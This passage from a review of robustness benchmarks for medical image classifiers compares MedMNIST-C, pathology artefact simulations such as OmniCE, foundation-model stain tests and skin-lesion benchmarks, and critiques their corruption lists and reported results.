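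The corruptions for fundus photographs are based on poor lighting, sensor noise and blur. The list only lowers brightness and contrast, so it does not test overexposure. The lists for OCT and breast ultrasound both include speckle noise, which has a clear physical cause in these modalities. Di Salvo and colleagues write that speckle lowers contrast in OCT images, so the separate contrast corruption may partly repeat its effect.

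The kidney-cell images come from high-throughput microscopy, for which MedMNIST-C cites impulse noise, blur and uneven illumination as problems. The brightness corruption imitates uneven illumination only weakly, because it applies a single intensity setting to the whole image, while a badly placed lamp would make one side brighter than the other.

The MedMNIST-C corruptions for CT leave out some known faults. None has the circular shape of ring artefacts, which are bands that a faulty detector element can cause. *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* (2025) added ring artefacts to OrganAMNIST, the same CT dataset, by altering the sinogram, which records the X-ray measurements from each angle before software turns them into an image.

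### Differences between the paper and the software

For RetinaMNIST, Di Salvo and colleagues name Gaussian and defocus blur in the text of their paper, but defocus and motion blur in its table. Both versions give eight corruptions, so the total doesn't show which is correct. Their software lists the corruptions and settings in registry.py, and anyone who reports results on RetinaMNIST should name the blurs in that file.

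The counts for three other datasets do match. *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (Shehu, Flomo and colleagues, 2026) used version 0.1.0 of the software and reports 11 corruptions each for colon tissue and blood cells, and 15 for skin lesions.

The categories also vary slightly. Di Salvo and colleagues list gamma under colour on their university web page but under task-specific in the paper's table, which affects any score for a single category. The name can also cause confusion, because an entry in an online dataset catalogue describes a MedMNIST-C with 16 corruptions for every dataset (the ImageNet-C set without snow, frost and fog), not the corruptions in the table above.

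### The balanced error scores

MedMNIST-C uses the two ImageNet-C formulas, including the division by AlexNet's results, but replaces plain error with balanced error. The corruption error becomes the balanced error (BE), and the relative corruption error becomes the relative balanced error (rBE). Each dataset's score is the average over all its corruptions. The paper uses BE for both the raw error and the normalised score. A final BE of 76 means the model's error is 76% of AlexNet's, so its raw error may be much lower than 76%.

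ChestMNIST has 14 findings, and one X-ray can show several of them, so Di Salvo and colleagues score each finding separately and average the scores. RetinaMNIST has five ordered grades of disease, but they treat the grades as unrelated classes, so mistaking the most severe grade for the mildest counts the same as being one grade off.

Every corruption has equal weight within its dataset, so the length and makeup of each list affect the score. Colour changes make up five of the 11 corruptions for slides, but only one of the six for OCT. Two datasets can therefore have different scores partly because their lists emphasise different kinds of damage.

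### Results for five networks

Di Salvo and colleagues tested AlexNet and four newer networks. ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16 are, like AlexNet, convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns into larger ones. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and compares each patch with all the others.

All five models started from weights learned on ImageNet. The researchers trained them on the clean images of each medical dataset for up to 100 passes through the data, using results on the validation images to decide whether to stop earlier. They used the same optimiser and initial learning rate throughout, and averaged three runs with different random seeds. The accuracy figures in the table are balanced accuracies in percent, averaged over the 12 datasets.

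| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Loss in points | BE | rBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 62.3 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 8.0 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 138.4 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

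Clean accuracy predicted corrupted accuracy poorly. DenseNet121 was slightly better than AlexNet on clean images and 3.5 points worse on corrupted ones. ViT-B/16 ranked third on clean images, but it had the highest corrupted accuracy by about 6 points, and its accuracy dropped less than half as much as any other network's.

Di Salvo and colleagues call VGG16's performance drop severe because its rBE is 114, although VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet on average. Both can be true because rBE averages the ratios of VGG16's drop to AlexNet's, and a ratio can be very large for a corruption that barely affects AlexNet.

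The next table gives the BE for each category of corruption. AlexNet scores 100 in every column.

| Network | Digital | Noise | Blur | Colour | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 177 | 110 | 123 | 148 | 95 |
| DenseNet121 | 145 | 124 | 100 | 124 | 78 |
| VGG16 | 128 | 87 | 91 | 84 | 80 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74 | 50 | 77 | 80 | 71 |

Compared with AlexNet, the newer convolutional networks did worst on JPEG compression and pixelation. ResNet50's balanced error in this category was 77% higher than AlexNet's, and even VGG16's was 28% higher. ViT-B/16 did better than AlexNet in every category, and its error under noise was half of AlexNet's.

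Di Salvo and colleagues conclude that task-specific corruptions had the least impact on ResNet50, DenseNet121 and ViT-B/16. This does not match their figures for ViT-B/16. Its lowest score was 50, for noise, compared with 71 for task-specific corruptions. The figures are also a weak basis for ranking categories by impact, because each is relative to AlexNet. A low score can mean that the corruption did little harm or that AlexNet performed very badly on it.

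The task-specific column is also a weak measure of robustness to bubbles, stain deposits or black corners. Only eight datasets have task-specific corruptions, and in five of them the corruption is gamma, which changes the middle greys. A model could do well in this category mainly because it is robust to that change.

The comparison of architectures reports only averages across datasets and across the three runs, so it is unclear whether ViT-B/16 led on most datasets or gained its advantage on a few. A small test set such as breast ultrasound, where one image is 0.6% of the total, has the same weight in the final average as a CT dataset with thousands of images.

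### Why did ResNet50 do badly?

ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7% on ImageNet-C, well below AlexNet's 100%. Its score on MedMNIST-C is 131.5. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that training set size might play an important role in this difference. ImageNet has more than a million training images, while most of the medical datasets have fewer than 35,000.

Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which explained most of ResNet-50's good score on ImageNet-C. On the medical datasets, ResNet-50 was 3.3 points worse than AlexNet even without corruption. The relative scores are a fairer comparison because they account for clean accuracy. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is much higher on MedMNIST-C (166%) than on ImageNet-C (105%), but it was already slightly worse than AlexNet's on ImageNet-C.

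ResNet50's low clean score may mean that it was not trained well on some datasets. All the networks used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. Tuning each network separately on the validation images would reduce this concern.

Another possible cause is batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks use to rescale their internal signals with averages stored during training. When a corruption darkens or blurs the image, those averages may no longer fit. The two networks with the worst results, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, use batch normalisation in their standard versions, while AlexNet, VGG16 and ViT-B/16 do not. Shehu and colleagues chose a different method for their own small network, and point out that it does not depend on stored averages.

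Di Salvo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and five networks are too few to support it on their own. The networks also differ in depth, size and the way they combine information across the image. A direct test would compare two versions of VGG16, one with batch normalisation and one without. To test the effect of training set size, researchers could train ResNet50 on smaller and smaller samples of one large dataset, such as the kidney cell images.

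The experiment shows that a ranking from ImageNet-C may not hold for medical images. It cannot show whether the cause is the medical content, the amount of data, the choice of corruptions or the training.

### How far the corruptions have support

The evidence for the corruptions comes from earlier papers on artefacts and image quality. These papers provide evidence that bubbles occur on slides and speckle occurs in ultrasound, but less evidence about whether a particular script produces a convincing bubble or how often bubbles appear in a hospital's slides.

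The paper reports no study in which clinicians judged the images, no comparison with real damaged images, and no check that an expert could still reach the original diagnosis at each severity level.

The corruptions lowered the accuracy of five common networks, some more than others. In a separate experiment, training on some categories of corruption improved results on the categories left out, so the corruptions share effects that a network can learn to handle. Neither result shows that the corruptions resemble clinical faults.

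The software also lets users load all of a dataset's test corruptions with a few lines of code and apply them at random to the training images. This is convenient for anyone who wants a more robust model, but researchers who use the corruptions for both training and testing need to report it, as Hendrycks and Dietterich asked for ImageNet-C.

### Criticism and later use

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) criticize MedMNIST-C most directly in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. They object to its low-resolution source images, its use of different corruptions for each modality, and its lack of attention to how little fine detail medical images contain. They built their own benchmark, MediMeta-C, which applies the same seven corruptions to five datasets, but also used MedMNIST-C as a second test.

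The objection about resolution is partly valid, since shrinking images removes detail before the test begins. The objection to modality-specific corruptions is less convincing. Using one list for all modalities makes scores easier to compare, but it brings back the problem of corruptions with no clear cause in some images. For instance, MediMeta-C includes zoom blur, which has no obvious equivalent in a chest X-ray.

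To support the third objection, Imam and colleagues split images into coarse and fine patterns with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. They found that medical images contain more coarse patterns than natural photographs, and that this difference was clearer in MediMeta-C than in MedMNIST-C. They also showed that a network represents their clean and corrupted images differently, and took this to confirm that the corruptions are realistic. But unrealistic corruptions could produce the same separation, so a comparison with scans that have real faults would be better evidence.

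Other researchers have used the software unmodified. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026) applied the software's standard corruptions at all five severity levels to the blood-cell test images and left the training images clean.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used MedMNIST-C to study why networks fail. They looked at nonrobust features, which are patterns that help a network predict the right class but that a tiny, deliberate change to the image can reverse. People usually cannot see or interpret these patterns.

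To test whether such patterns are useful, they trained a network normally. They then altered each training image very slightly, until the network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, and relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new dataset would look like the old one with wrong labels. A second network trained on it could only learn the real classes from the hidden patterns. It still scored 59.2% on clean colon-tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the two-class pneumonia dataset.

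Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training, which trains networks to resist such changes, and tested the resulting networks on MedMNIST-C. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for two of their five datasets.

| Dataset | Normal training, clean | Normal training, corrupted | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 88.6 | 24.9 | 76.1 | 45.8 |
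| Retinal OCT | 82.9 | 27.7 | 72.6 | 60.9 |

Adversarial training lowered scores by 10 to 12 points on clean images and raised them by 21 to 33 points on corrupted ones. It helped on every dataset except pneumonia. Mouton and colleagues believe that normally trained networks fail on corrupted images because they rely on nonrobust features. The results fit this view, although adversarial training changes a network in other ways too. Mu and Gilmer found that adversarial training had the opposite effect on handwritten digits.

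On corrupted OCT images, Mouton and colleagues' normally trained networks scored only 2.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The networks in the original experiment lost between 7 and 20 points on average across all 12 datasets. Mouton and colleagues used 32 × 32 pixel images, a different network and no ImageNet weights, any of which could have made their results worse. They note that they tested only artificial corruptions, and recommend tests on independently collected images.

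Shehu and colleagues used the benchmark to test LiteMed-ViT, a very small vision transformer with 234,000 parameters. They trained it partly on the predictions of a larger convolutional network, ResNet18. The next table gives plain accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs. The figures for corrupted images are also averaged over all corruptions and severity levels.

| Dataset | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, corrupted | LiteMed-ViT, clean | LiteMed-ViT, corrupted |
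|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 96.29 | 72.47 | 95.05 | 75.59 |
| Skin lesions | 76.95 | 72.35 | 74.26 | 71.70 |
| Colon tissue | 90.63 | 79.11 | 89.15 | 77.99 |

The small transformer was more accurate than ResNet18 on corrupted images of blood cells, less accurate on colon tissue, and about equally accurate on skin. These results are more mixed than those of the original experiment, where ViT-B/16 clearly led. ResNet18's accuracy on blood cells varied widely around its average, from 89.6% at the mildest corruption level to 58.8% at the strongest.

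The small losses on skin images are partly misleading. A model that labels every lesion as an ordinary mole would be right 66.9% of the time, because that class makes up most of the dataset. At the highest severity, all three compact convolutional networks in the study scored below that.

Image size may also have helped. Shehu and colleagues created the corrupted images at 128 × 128 pixels and then shrank them to 28 × 28, which again merges about 21 pixels into one. This would weaken the four noise corruptions on the skin list but would not have that effect on the blood and colon lists, which contain no noise. For this reason among others, their scores are useful for comparing their own models, and Shehu and colleagues warn against comparing the scores with published MedMNIST-C results.

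## How do pathology benchmarks imitate faults in slides and scans?

MedMNIST-C adds bubbles and stain deposits to its tissue and blood-cell images, but no folds, tears or uneven staining. Benchmarks built by pathology researchers cover more types of fault. Some use ordinary image filters, some simulate the physical cause of each fault, and some paste pieces of real faults onto clean images.

### From tissue to digital image

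A pathologist usually diagnoses cancer from a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide. Laboratory staff fix the tissue, usually in formalin, to stop it from decaying. They replace its water with wax, cut the wax block into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, lay a slice on glass and dissolve the wax. They then stain the tissue, which is nearly transparent, to give it colour. The standard stain, H&E, combines haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, with eosin, which turns most other structures pink. Staff seal the tissue under a thin glass cover, and a scanner photographs the slide one small area at a time and joins the photographs into one large image.

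*Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traced 21 faults to steps in this process. The table also includes faults from *HistoART* (2025), a tool that detects artefacts, and from *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

| Step | Faults | Typical cause |
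|---|---|---|
| Removal and fixing | Damaged tissue, formalin pigment | Biopsy tools, the fixing fluid |
| Cutting | Cracks, fine knife lines | Damaged blade |
| Cutting | Parallel tears like a Venetian blind | Vibrating blade |
| Cutting | Thick and thin bands | Loose knife |
| Laying on glass | Folds | Tissue that does not lie flat |
| Staining | Colour too strong or too weak | Wrong concentration or time |
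| Staining | Uneven patches of colour | Leftover wax, solvent or alkali |
| Staining | Dark deposits | Undissolved stain |
| Covering | Bubbles, dust, fingerprints | Trapped air, careless handling |
| Scanning | Blur, wrong exposure, colour cast | Focus and lighting |
| Storage | Compression damage | Small file size |

According to *GrandQC*, a study of slide quality control, virtually all digital slides contain several artefacts. One fault can also cause another. Folded tissue is thicker than the tissue around it, and a high-magnification lens keeps only a thin layer in focus. *Preparing data for pathological artificial intelligence with clinical-grade performance* (2022) explains that uneven tissue causes local blur, which scanners cannot fully correct at their working speed. Most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, so they do not test such combinations.

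### A stress test for a prostate cancer detector

*Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021) tested one network on a wide range of faults. The network labels small squares of a prostate slide, called patches, as tumour, benign gland or other tissue. Its accuracy in earlier tests on outside slides was above 98%.

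One study reproduced nine artefacts. It used image processing to create blur, elastic distortion and changes in brightness, contrast and staining. It also overlaid the image patches with dark spots, threads, greasy fingerprints and stray squamous cells (flat surface cells that contaminate a biopsy), all cut from routine slides. JPEG compression, flips and rotations brought the total to twelve alterations.

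The six test sets came from four institutions and contained 120,000 patches each. The network had already classified every patch correctly, so its F1 score started at 1.

Flips and rotations are a useful control because they don't change whether a patch contains tumour. The model had classified every patch correctly before it was altered, so the F1 score started at 1 and could only fall. Flips and rotations lowered it by up to 0.024, and some borderline patches would probably change class after almost any alteration. Elastic distortion lowered the score to between 0.959 and 0.980, so its mildest form did no more harm than a rotation. Threads, which also blur the tissue around them, brought it as low as 0.92.

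Blur was more serious. With a blur filter three pixels wide, the network missed 2,476 of 50,000 tumour patches (about 5%), although pathologists still found the images tolerable. It missed 372 with a filter one pixel wide, the mildest setting. A filter that size normally leaves an image unchanged, so another part of the processing may have caused those errors.

The results also depended on the original images. Extra brightness and contrast had a strong effect on one test set. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues found that the scanner's operator had adjusted that set by eye, so the same increase started from a different baseline. The kind of benign tissue mattered too. Under flips, rotations, elastic distortion, stray squamous cells and extra contrast, the three sets with benign patches from right beside a tumour produced up to four times as many false alarms as two sets with benign patches mostly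 from healthier slides.

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues left out folds because they were hard to generate, and pen marks because laboratories normally scan slides before pathologists receive them. They tested only one network, so they could not determine whether some designs handle these faults better than others.

### Nine corruptions from simple image processing

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 networks on two image collections. PatchCamelyon contains lymph node patches of 96 × 96 pixels, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the nodes. LocalTCT contains cervical cell images of 224 × 224 pixels in six classes. They applied nine corruptions at five severity levels to the validation images and called the results PatchCamelyon-C and LocalTCT-C.

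The code for each corruption is short:

- JPEG: save the image in compressed form and reload it.
- Pixelation: resize the image and return it to its original size.
- Defocus and motion blur: apply a filter that mixes neighbouring pixels.
- Brightness, saturation and hue: change one channel of a colour format that stores these three properties separately.
- Pen mark and bubble: blend the image with a stored example.

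Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these corruptions are not equivalent to real ones, although experts judged most of a small sample plausible. The table shows error rates in percent for seven of the networks. The rates for corrupted images are averaged over all corruptions and levels.

| Network | PatchCamelyon, clean | PatchCamelyon, corrupted | LocalTCT, clean | LocalTCT, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
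| AlexNet | 14.9 | 26.9 | 16.1 | 30.6 |
| VGG16 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 30.2 |
| ResNet50 | 12.5 | 28.8 | 13.0 | 31.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.7 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 30.2 |
| EfficientNetB7 | 10.4 | 24.9 | 12.6 | 26.4 |
| ViT | – | – | 15.3 | 30.9 |
| DeiT | – | – | 13.9 | 27.8 |

Three vision transformers, including ViT and DeiT, have no PatchCamelyon results because they did not train reliably on such small images.

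Corruption multiplied the error of the ten networks by 1.8 to 2.8. MobileNetV2 had the lowest error on clean PatchCamelyon images but the eighth lowest on corrupted ones. ResNet50 made more errors than AlexNet on both corrupted datasets, as it did in MedMNIST-C.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than most convolutional networks, because corruption increased their errors by a smaller factor. The case is weak for ViT. Its error on clean images was already high, which keeps that factor low, and it made more errors than VGG16 on the corrupted images.

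The type of corruption mattered more than the choice of network. On PatchCamelyon, most networks had an error above 30% under defocus and below 20% under pen marks. Defocus blurs every nucleus in the patch, while a pen mark may leave much of the tissue clear. Individual networks also had particular weaknesses. AlexNet's error was 21.0% under JPEG compression and 38.5% under hue changes. But the severity levels aren't calibrated to match across corruptions, so stronger pen marks or weaker defocus at level 3 could narrow the gap between those two.

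### Predicting errors on separate test images

Developers usually choose between networks by comparing their errors on validation images. Zhang and colleagues checked whether errors on their corrupted images predicted errors on a separate test set better than validation errors did. For LocalTCT, the test images came from more than six hospitals that had supplied no training or validation images. The table gives the correlation with test error, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means no such relation.

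| Dataset | Clean validation error | Corrupted validation error |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LocalTCT | −0.02 | 0.45 |

The introduction to the paper gives the LocalTCT figures as PatchCamelyon's, but the results section and its graphs agree with the table.

The LocalTCT result is more interesting because clean validation error did not predict performance at new hospitals. However, each correlation comes from only 30 points. If the points were independent, the standard 95% intervals would be about −0.38 to 0.34 for the clean LocalTCT images and 0.11 to 0.70 for the corrupted ones. These intervals overlap, and the PatchCamelyon intervals overlap even more. The points probably include repeated training runs of the same networks, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

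Even a correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in test error. The corrupted images may help a developer reject a fragile network, but they can't replace images from another hospital.

### Corruptions built from physical causes

Huang and colleagues designed their method, OmniCE, to base each corruption on how the fault arises. It groups the 21 faults under three "engines": chemical for staining, mechanical for deformation, and optical for focus, lighting and objects that cover the tissue.

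The chemical engine separates the two stains. Stain absorbs light, and the Beer–Lambert law makes the absorption of several stains easy to add up. For each colour channel with brightness $I$ out of 255, the optical density is

$$\text{OD} = -\ln\left(\frac{I}{255}\right) \approx h\,s_H + e\,s_E$$

where $s_H$ and $s_E$ describe how strongly haematoxylin and eosin absorb that colour, and $h$ and $e$ are the amounts of each stain at that pixel. The software estimates these quantities from the image, multiplies one stain's contribution by a chosen factor, and converts the result back to brightness.

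Suppose a pixel has a red value of 64, which is an optical density of 1.38, and haematoxylin contributes 1.00 of this. Halving the haematoxylin lowers the total density to 0.88, so the red value rises to 106. The eosin stays the same, whereas an ordinary brightness change would lighten both stains. To imitate leftover wax or solvent, OmniCE changes the factor in random areas instead of across the whole image.

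The mechanical engine uses ANSYS Workbench, an engineering program that calculates how objects bend and stretch. For a crack, Huang and colleagues:

1. draw irregular cracks in a model of a thin sheet;
2. set the sheet's material and stiffness, using polymers as a stand-in for tissue;
3. apply a force and record how each part of the sheet moves;
4. rotate the resulting pattern at random and move the pieces of the real image in the same way.

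OmniCE simulates folds with ready-made patterns. Where two layers of tissue overlap, it adds their optical densities, so if each layer lets through half the light, the two together let through a quarter. *iSight* (2026), a study of another kind of tissue stain, represents folds and scanning faults more simply, with black or grey rectangles. These hide the tissue completely, whereas a real fold darkens and moves it.

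OmniCE's optical engine calculates a point-spread function for defocus, which describes how an out-of-focus lens spreads the light from a single point. It calculates this function from the wavelength of the light, the refractive index and the numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles from which the lens collects light. It does this separately for the red, green and blue channels, then blurs each channel with its own function.

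### What OmniCE found

Huang and colleagues trained six classification networks on clean images from PatchCamelyon and from a colon-tissue dataset, then tested them on 19 of the corruptions. Faults in lighting, colour and focus hurt performance most, while bubbles and knife lines had little effect. On PatchCamelyon, VGG16's error was about a third of AlexNet's on clean images, 43% with bubbles, 56% with weak H&E staining, and 127% with overexposure.

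They also tested four segmentation networks on 172 large images of bowel tissue and added folds and parallel tears to the list. They deformed the reference outlines along with the images. The scores are Dice coefficients, which measure overlap from 0 to 1.

| Condition | UNet | GCN | DCAN | Dense-UNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.781 | 0.746 | 0.783 | 0.758 |
| Weak haematoxylin | 0.345 | 0.445 | 0.242 | 0.450 |
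| Overexposure | 0.394 | 0.167 | 0.110 | 0.361 |
| Warm colour cast | 0.675 | 0.463 | 0.117 | 0.357 |
| Defocus | 0.718 | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.673 |
| Parallel tears | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 | 0.651 |
| Fold | 0.725 | 0.663 | 0.625 | 0.650 |
| Crack | 0.765 | 0.717 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| Bubble | 0.775 | 0.742 | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.692 | 0.640 | 0.532 | 0.647 |

DCAN scored slightly higher than the other networks on clean images but clearly lower on corrupted ones. Averages also hide large differences between faults. UNet lost more than half its score when haematoxylin was weak but almost nothing when eosin was weak (0.762), which makes sense because haematoxylin stains the nuclei.

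Such sensible patterns and the fall in scores at higher severity levels are not enough to prove that the corruptions imitate real faults, although Huang and colleagues argue that they are. Almost any filter that removes information would produce lower scores at higher strengths.

### Tests of pathology foundation models

Since these studies, many researchers have switched to foundation models, which are large networks trained without labels on huge collections of slides. A developer can keep such a network fixed and train a small classifier on its output.

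In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models and two ResNets on four datasets with eleven kinds of image alteration. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and averaged it over a range of alteration strengths. The average AUC was about 0.4–0.6 for noise, brightness and JPEG compression, 0.6–0.75 for stain and colour changes, and 0.8–1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom. The foundation models did better than the ResNets overall, but gains from larger models levelled off beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters.

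Blur was among the worst corruptions in Zhang and colleagues' test but among the mildest in the test by Yajnik and colleagues, who searched for the most harmful version of each alteration within a limit. This is closer to an adversarial attack than to a fixed corruption. An average near 0.4, below the chance level of 0.5, suggests that the search was steering models towards wrong answers. For pixel noise, the search could use the model's gradients, which is more efficient than the random search it used for rotation and compression. Part of the difference between the families of alterations may therefore be due to the search method.

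*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of stain separation as OmniCE, but takes its target values from real slides that a laboratory stained and scanned under known conditions. It excludes two staining conditions as unrealistically intense.

The 306 models predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours, in 738 patients with bowel cancer. Three foundation models supplied the image features for 300 of these models. The table shows changes in AUC in percentage points.

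| Simulated staining | Median change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weak H&E | −0.50 | 4.50 |
| Strong H&E | +0.12 | 4.36 |
| Very distinct stain colours | −0.07 | 3.17 |
| Very similar stain colours | −0.57 | 7.78 |

The typical changes were tiny compared with UNet's collapse under weak haematoxylin, but the tasks and models differ, and OmniCE weakened haematoxylin alone, up to a deliberately severe limit. Measured targets make it easier to tell what a result means for a laboratory, although some of the patients' slides had stain colours outside the range of the reference set.

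Accuracy only weakly predicted stability across stains. AUC on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911, and the gap between a model's AUC under its best and worst staining ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. The correlation between original AUC and this gap was −0.28 in the paper's results and −0.22 in its abstract. Most of the ten models that combined high accuracy with high stability used features from the foundation model UNI2-h.

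Parreño Centeno and colleagues cut pieces of real artefacts out of one set of slides and pasted them onto others, with target coverage of 5%, 15% or 30%. A network built on the foundation model CONCH v1.5 had to separate tumour from the supporting tissue around it. On 288 patches that already contained some artefacts, its Dice score fell from 0.914 before pasting to 0.836 at the 30% target.

Pasting a real fault into an image preserves its colour and texture without needing a formula for either. It doesn't reproduce the fault's effects on the surrounding tissue, such as stretching beside a fold. The reference outlines also stay the same, so the network is penalised for missing tissue that an opaque artefact has hidden.

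### Is physical modelling worth the trouble?

A physical model can produce faults that simple filters cannot, such as tears that pull tissue apart or a change in one stain but not the other. Its settings also correspond to physical quantities, so a laboratory can measure how much haematoxylin its slides contain and compare this with a benchmark. This is harder to do with a saturation setting.

The method takes more work and depends on more assumptions. A polymer sheet only approximates tissue, and Schoenpflug and colleagues warn that simple stain separation does not model blood, dead tissue or heavily pigmented areas well. Huang and colleagues left the detailed formulas and parameter values out of their paper and planned to release them later with the code, so readers cannot rebuild OmniCE from the paper alone. Zhang and colleagues' filters are much easier to reproduce.

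Even a physical simulation usually starts from a finished scan. It can only mix pixels that the camera has already recorded, whereas in a real microscope, light from tissue at different depths mixes before it is recorded. Researchers can check simulated focus blur against z-stacks, which are scans of one slide at several focal heights. *Whole-Slide Image Focus Quality* (2019) describes a network that learned to grade focus from partly simulated blur and was then tested on real slides, including 21 z-stacks. The researchers also found that a detector of breast cancer that had spread became steadily less accurate as focus got worse.

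It is less clear whether physical modelling changes which network performs best. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both tested five of the same network designs on PatchCamelyon. The first three columns of numbers are error rates in percent, and the last is error relative to AlexNet's.

| Network | Zhang, clean | Zhang, corrupted | OmniCE, clean | OmniCE, corrupted (AlexNet = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
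| VGG16 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 4.2 | 55.4 |
| ResNet18 | 11.1 | 24.8 | 4.2 | 55.0 |
| ResNet101 | 12.0 | 25.2 | 4.4 | 59.4 |
| ResNet50 | 12.5 | 28.8 | 4.5 | 61.6 |
| AlexNet | 14.9 | 26.9 | 12.9 | 100.0 |

The four newer networks rank in almost the same order under both suites, with VGG16 and ResNet18 nearly tied under OmniCE. But they also rank this way on clean images, so the agreement may have little to do with the corruptions. AlexNet does much worse in the OmniCE study, where its clean error was already three times that of the others. Huang and colleagues removed duplicate images, evened out the staining between hospitals and split the data differently, any of which could have contributed to AlexNet's worse result.

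The dataset seems to matter more than the method. ResNet101's relative error was 112 on OmniCE's colon-tissue images and 59 on PatchCamelyon. VGG16's was 62 on the colon-tissue images, close to its PatchCamelyon score.

Rankings of foundation models also vary with the test. Schoenpflug and colleagues found UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 more robust to simulated staining than Virchow2, and note that this contradicts earlier findings. One of the studies they cite, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), compared ten models on real differences between medical centres. Only one model's features reflected the biology of the tissue more than the centre that supplied the slide, and the margin was small. Centres differ in scanners and procedures as well as stains, so a model can handle simulated staining well and still be influenced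 by other signs of where a slide came from.

No study covered here tested the same trained networks on both simple and physically modelled corruptions. Testing them on both, and on real damaged slides, would show whether the physical modelling gives a better ranking of the networks.

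## What do benchmarks for skin, eye, radiology and endoscopy images change?

Benchmarks for other single modalities keep the basic design of ImageNet-C but change the corruptions, the task or the scores. In the skin benchmarks, a model still assigns one label to each image. In brain MRI and endoscopy, a model may have to outline a structure or estimate depth at every pixel, so a corruption can make the reference answer wrong as well as damage the image.

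### Skin lesions

Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021), in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, built a test for programs that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi (moles). It has three datasets:

- SAM (Skin Archive Munich) contains 319 unaltered dermatoscope images, 194 of melanomas and 125 of moles, all with a diagnosis from a biopsy. It has no connection with the Segment Anything model.
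- SAM-C contains altered copies that imitate low-quality images.
- SAM-P contains copies with small changes, to test whether a model's diagnosis stays the same.

All four convolutional networks that Maron and colleagues tested were susceptible to both the corruptions and the small changes. Several of the same researchers also studied the effect of minor image changes in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*.

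SAM-C and SAM-P are named after ImageNet-C and its companion, ImageNet-P. For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which a picture gradually changes, for example by tilting or getting brighter. For most kinds of change, they counted how often a model's prediction differed from one frame to the next. If the prediction changes three times in a 31-frame sequence, the flip rate is 3 out of 30, or 10%. A low flip rate doesn't mean the predictions are right. A model that labeled every lesion a melanoma would have a flip rate of zero and be right on 61% of the SAM images.

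Maron and colleagues released the images without the diagnoses, and developers send in their predictions for scoring. This makes it harder to tune a model to the test, but the benchmark depends on the group continuing to score results. The dataset also covers only 319 lesions. If a model classifies 80% of the SAM images correctly, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Adding more corrupted copies of the same lesions would barely narrow it.

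In *Assessing Robustness of Deep learning Methods in Dermatological Workflow*, Mishra, Imaizumi and colleagues (2020) ran a simpler test on 7,259 images of ten skin conditions, including acne, hair loss and ulcers. Many of the images were ordinary photographs from volunteers. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Clean test | Noisy test | Blurred test |
|---|---|---|---|
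| Clean | 86.90 | 68.31 | 74.85 |
| Noisy | 75.60 | 80.92 | – |

Training on noisy images raised accuracy on noisy images by about 13 points and lowered it on clean ones by about 11.

The names of these corruptions are misleading. Mishra and colleagues made up to 5% of the pixels black or white and called this shot noise, but it is impulse noise. Their "motion blur" is a Gaussian filter five pixels wide, which blurs the image equally in all directions, while real movement blurs it along a path. They also reported a single accuracy for each corruption, with no severity levels, so their results cannot show how performance changes as the corruption gets worse.

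Mishra and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on SD-198, a separate collection of user-submitted skin photographs, where its accuracy was 32%. Accuracy fell much further than it did under either corruption, but differences in labelling may explain part of the drop. A dermatologist had to fit the SD-198 diagnoses into the ten original classes, and some matches were loose. For example, the class for pale patches of skin included Beau's lines, which are grooves in the nails.

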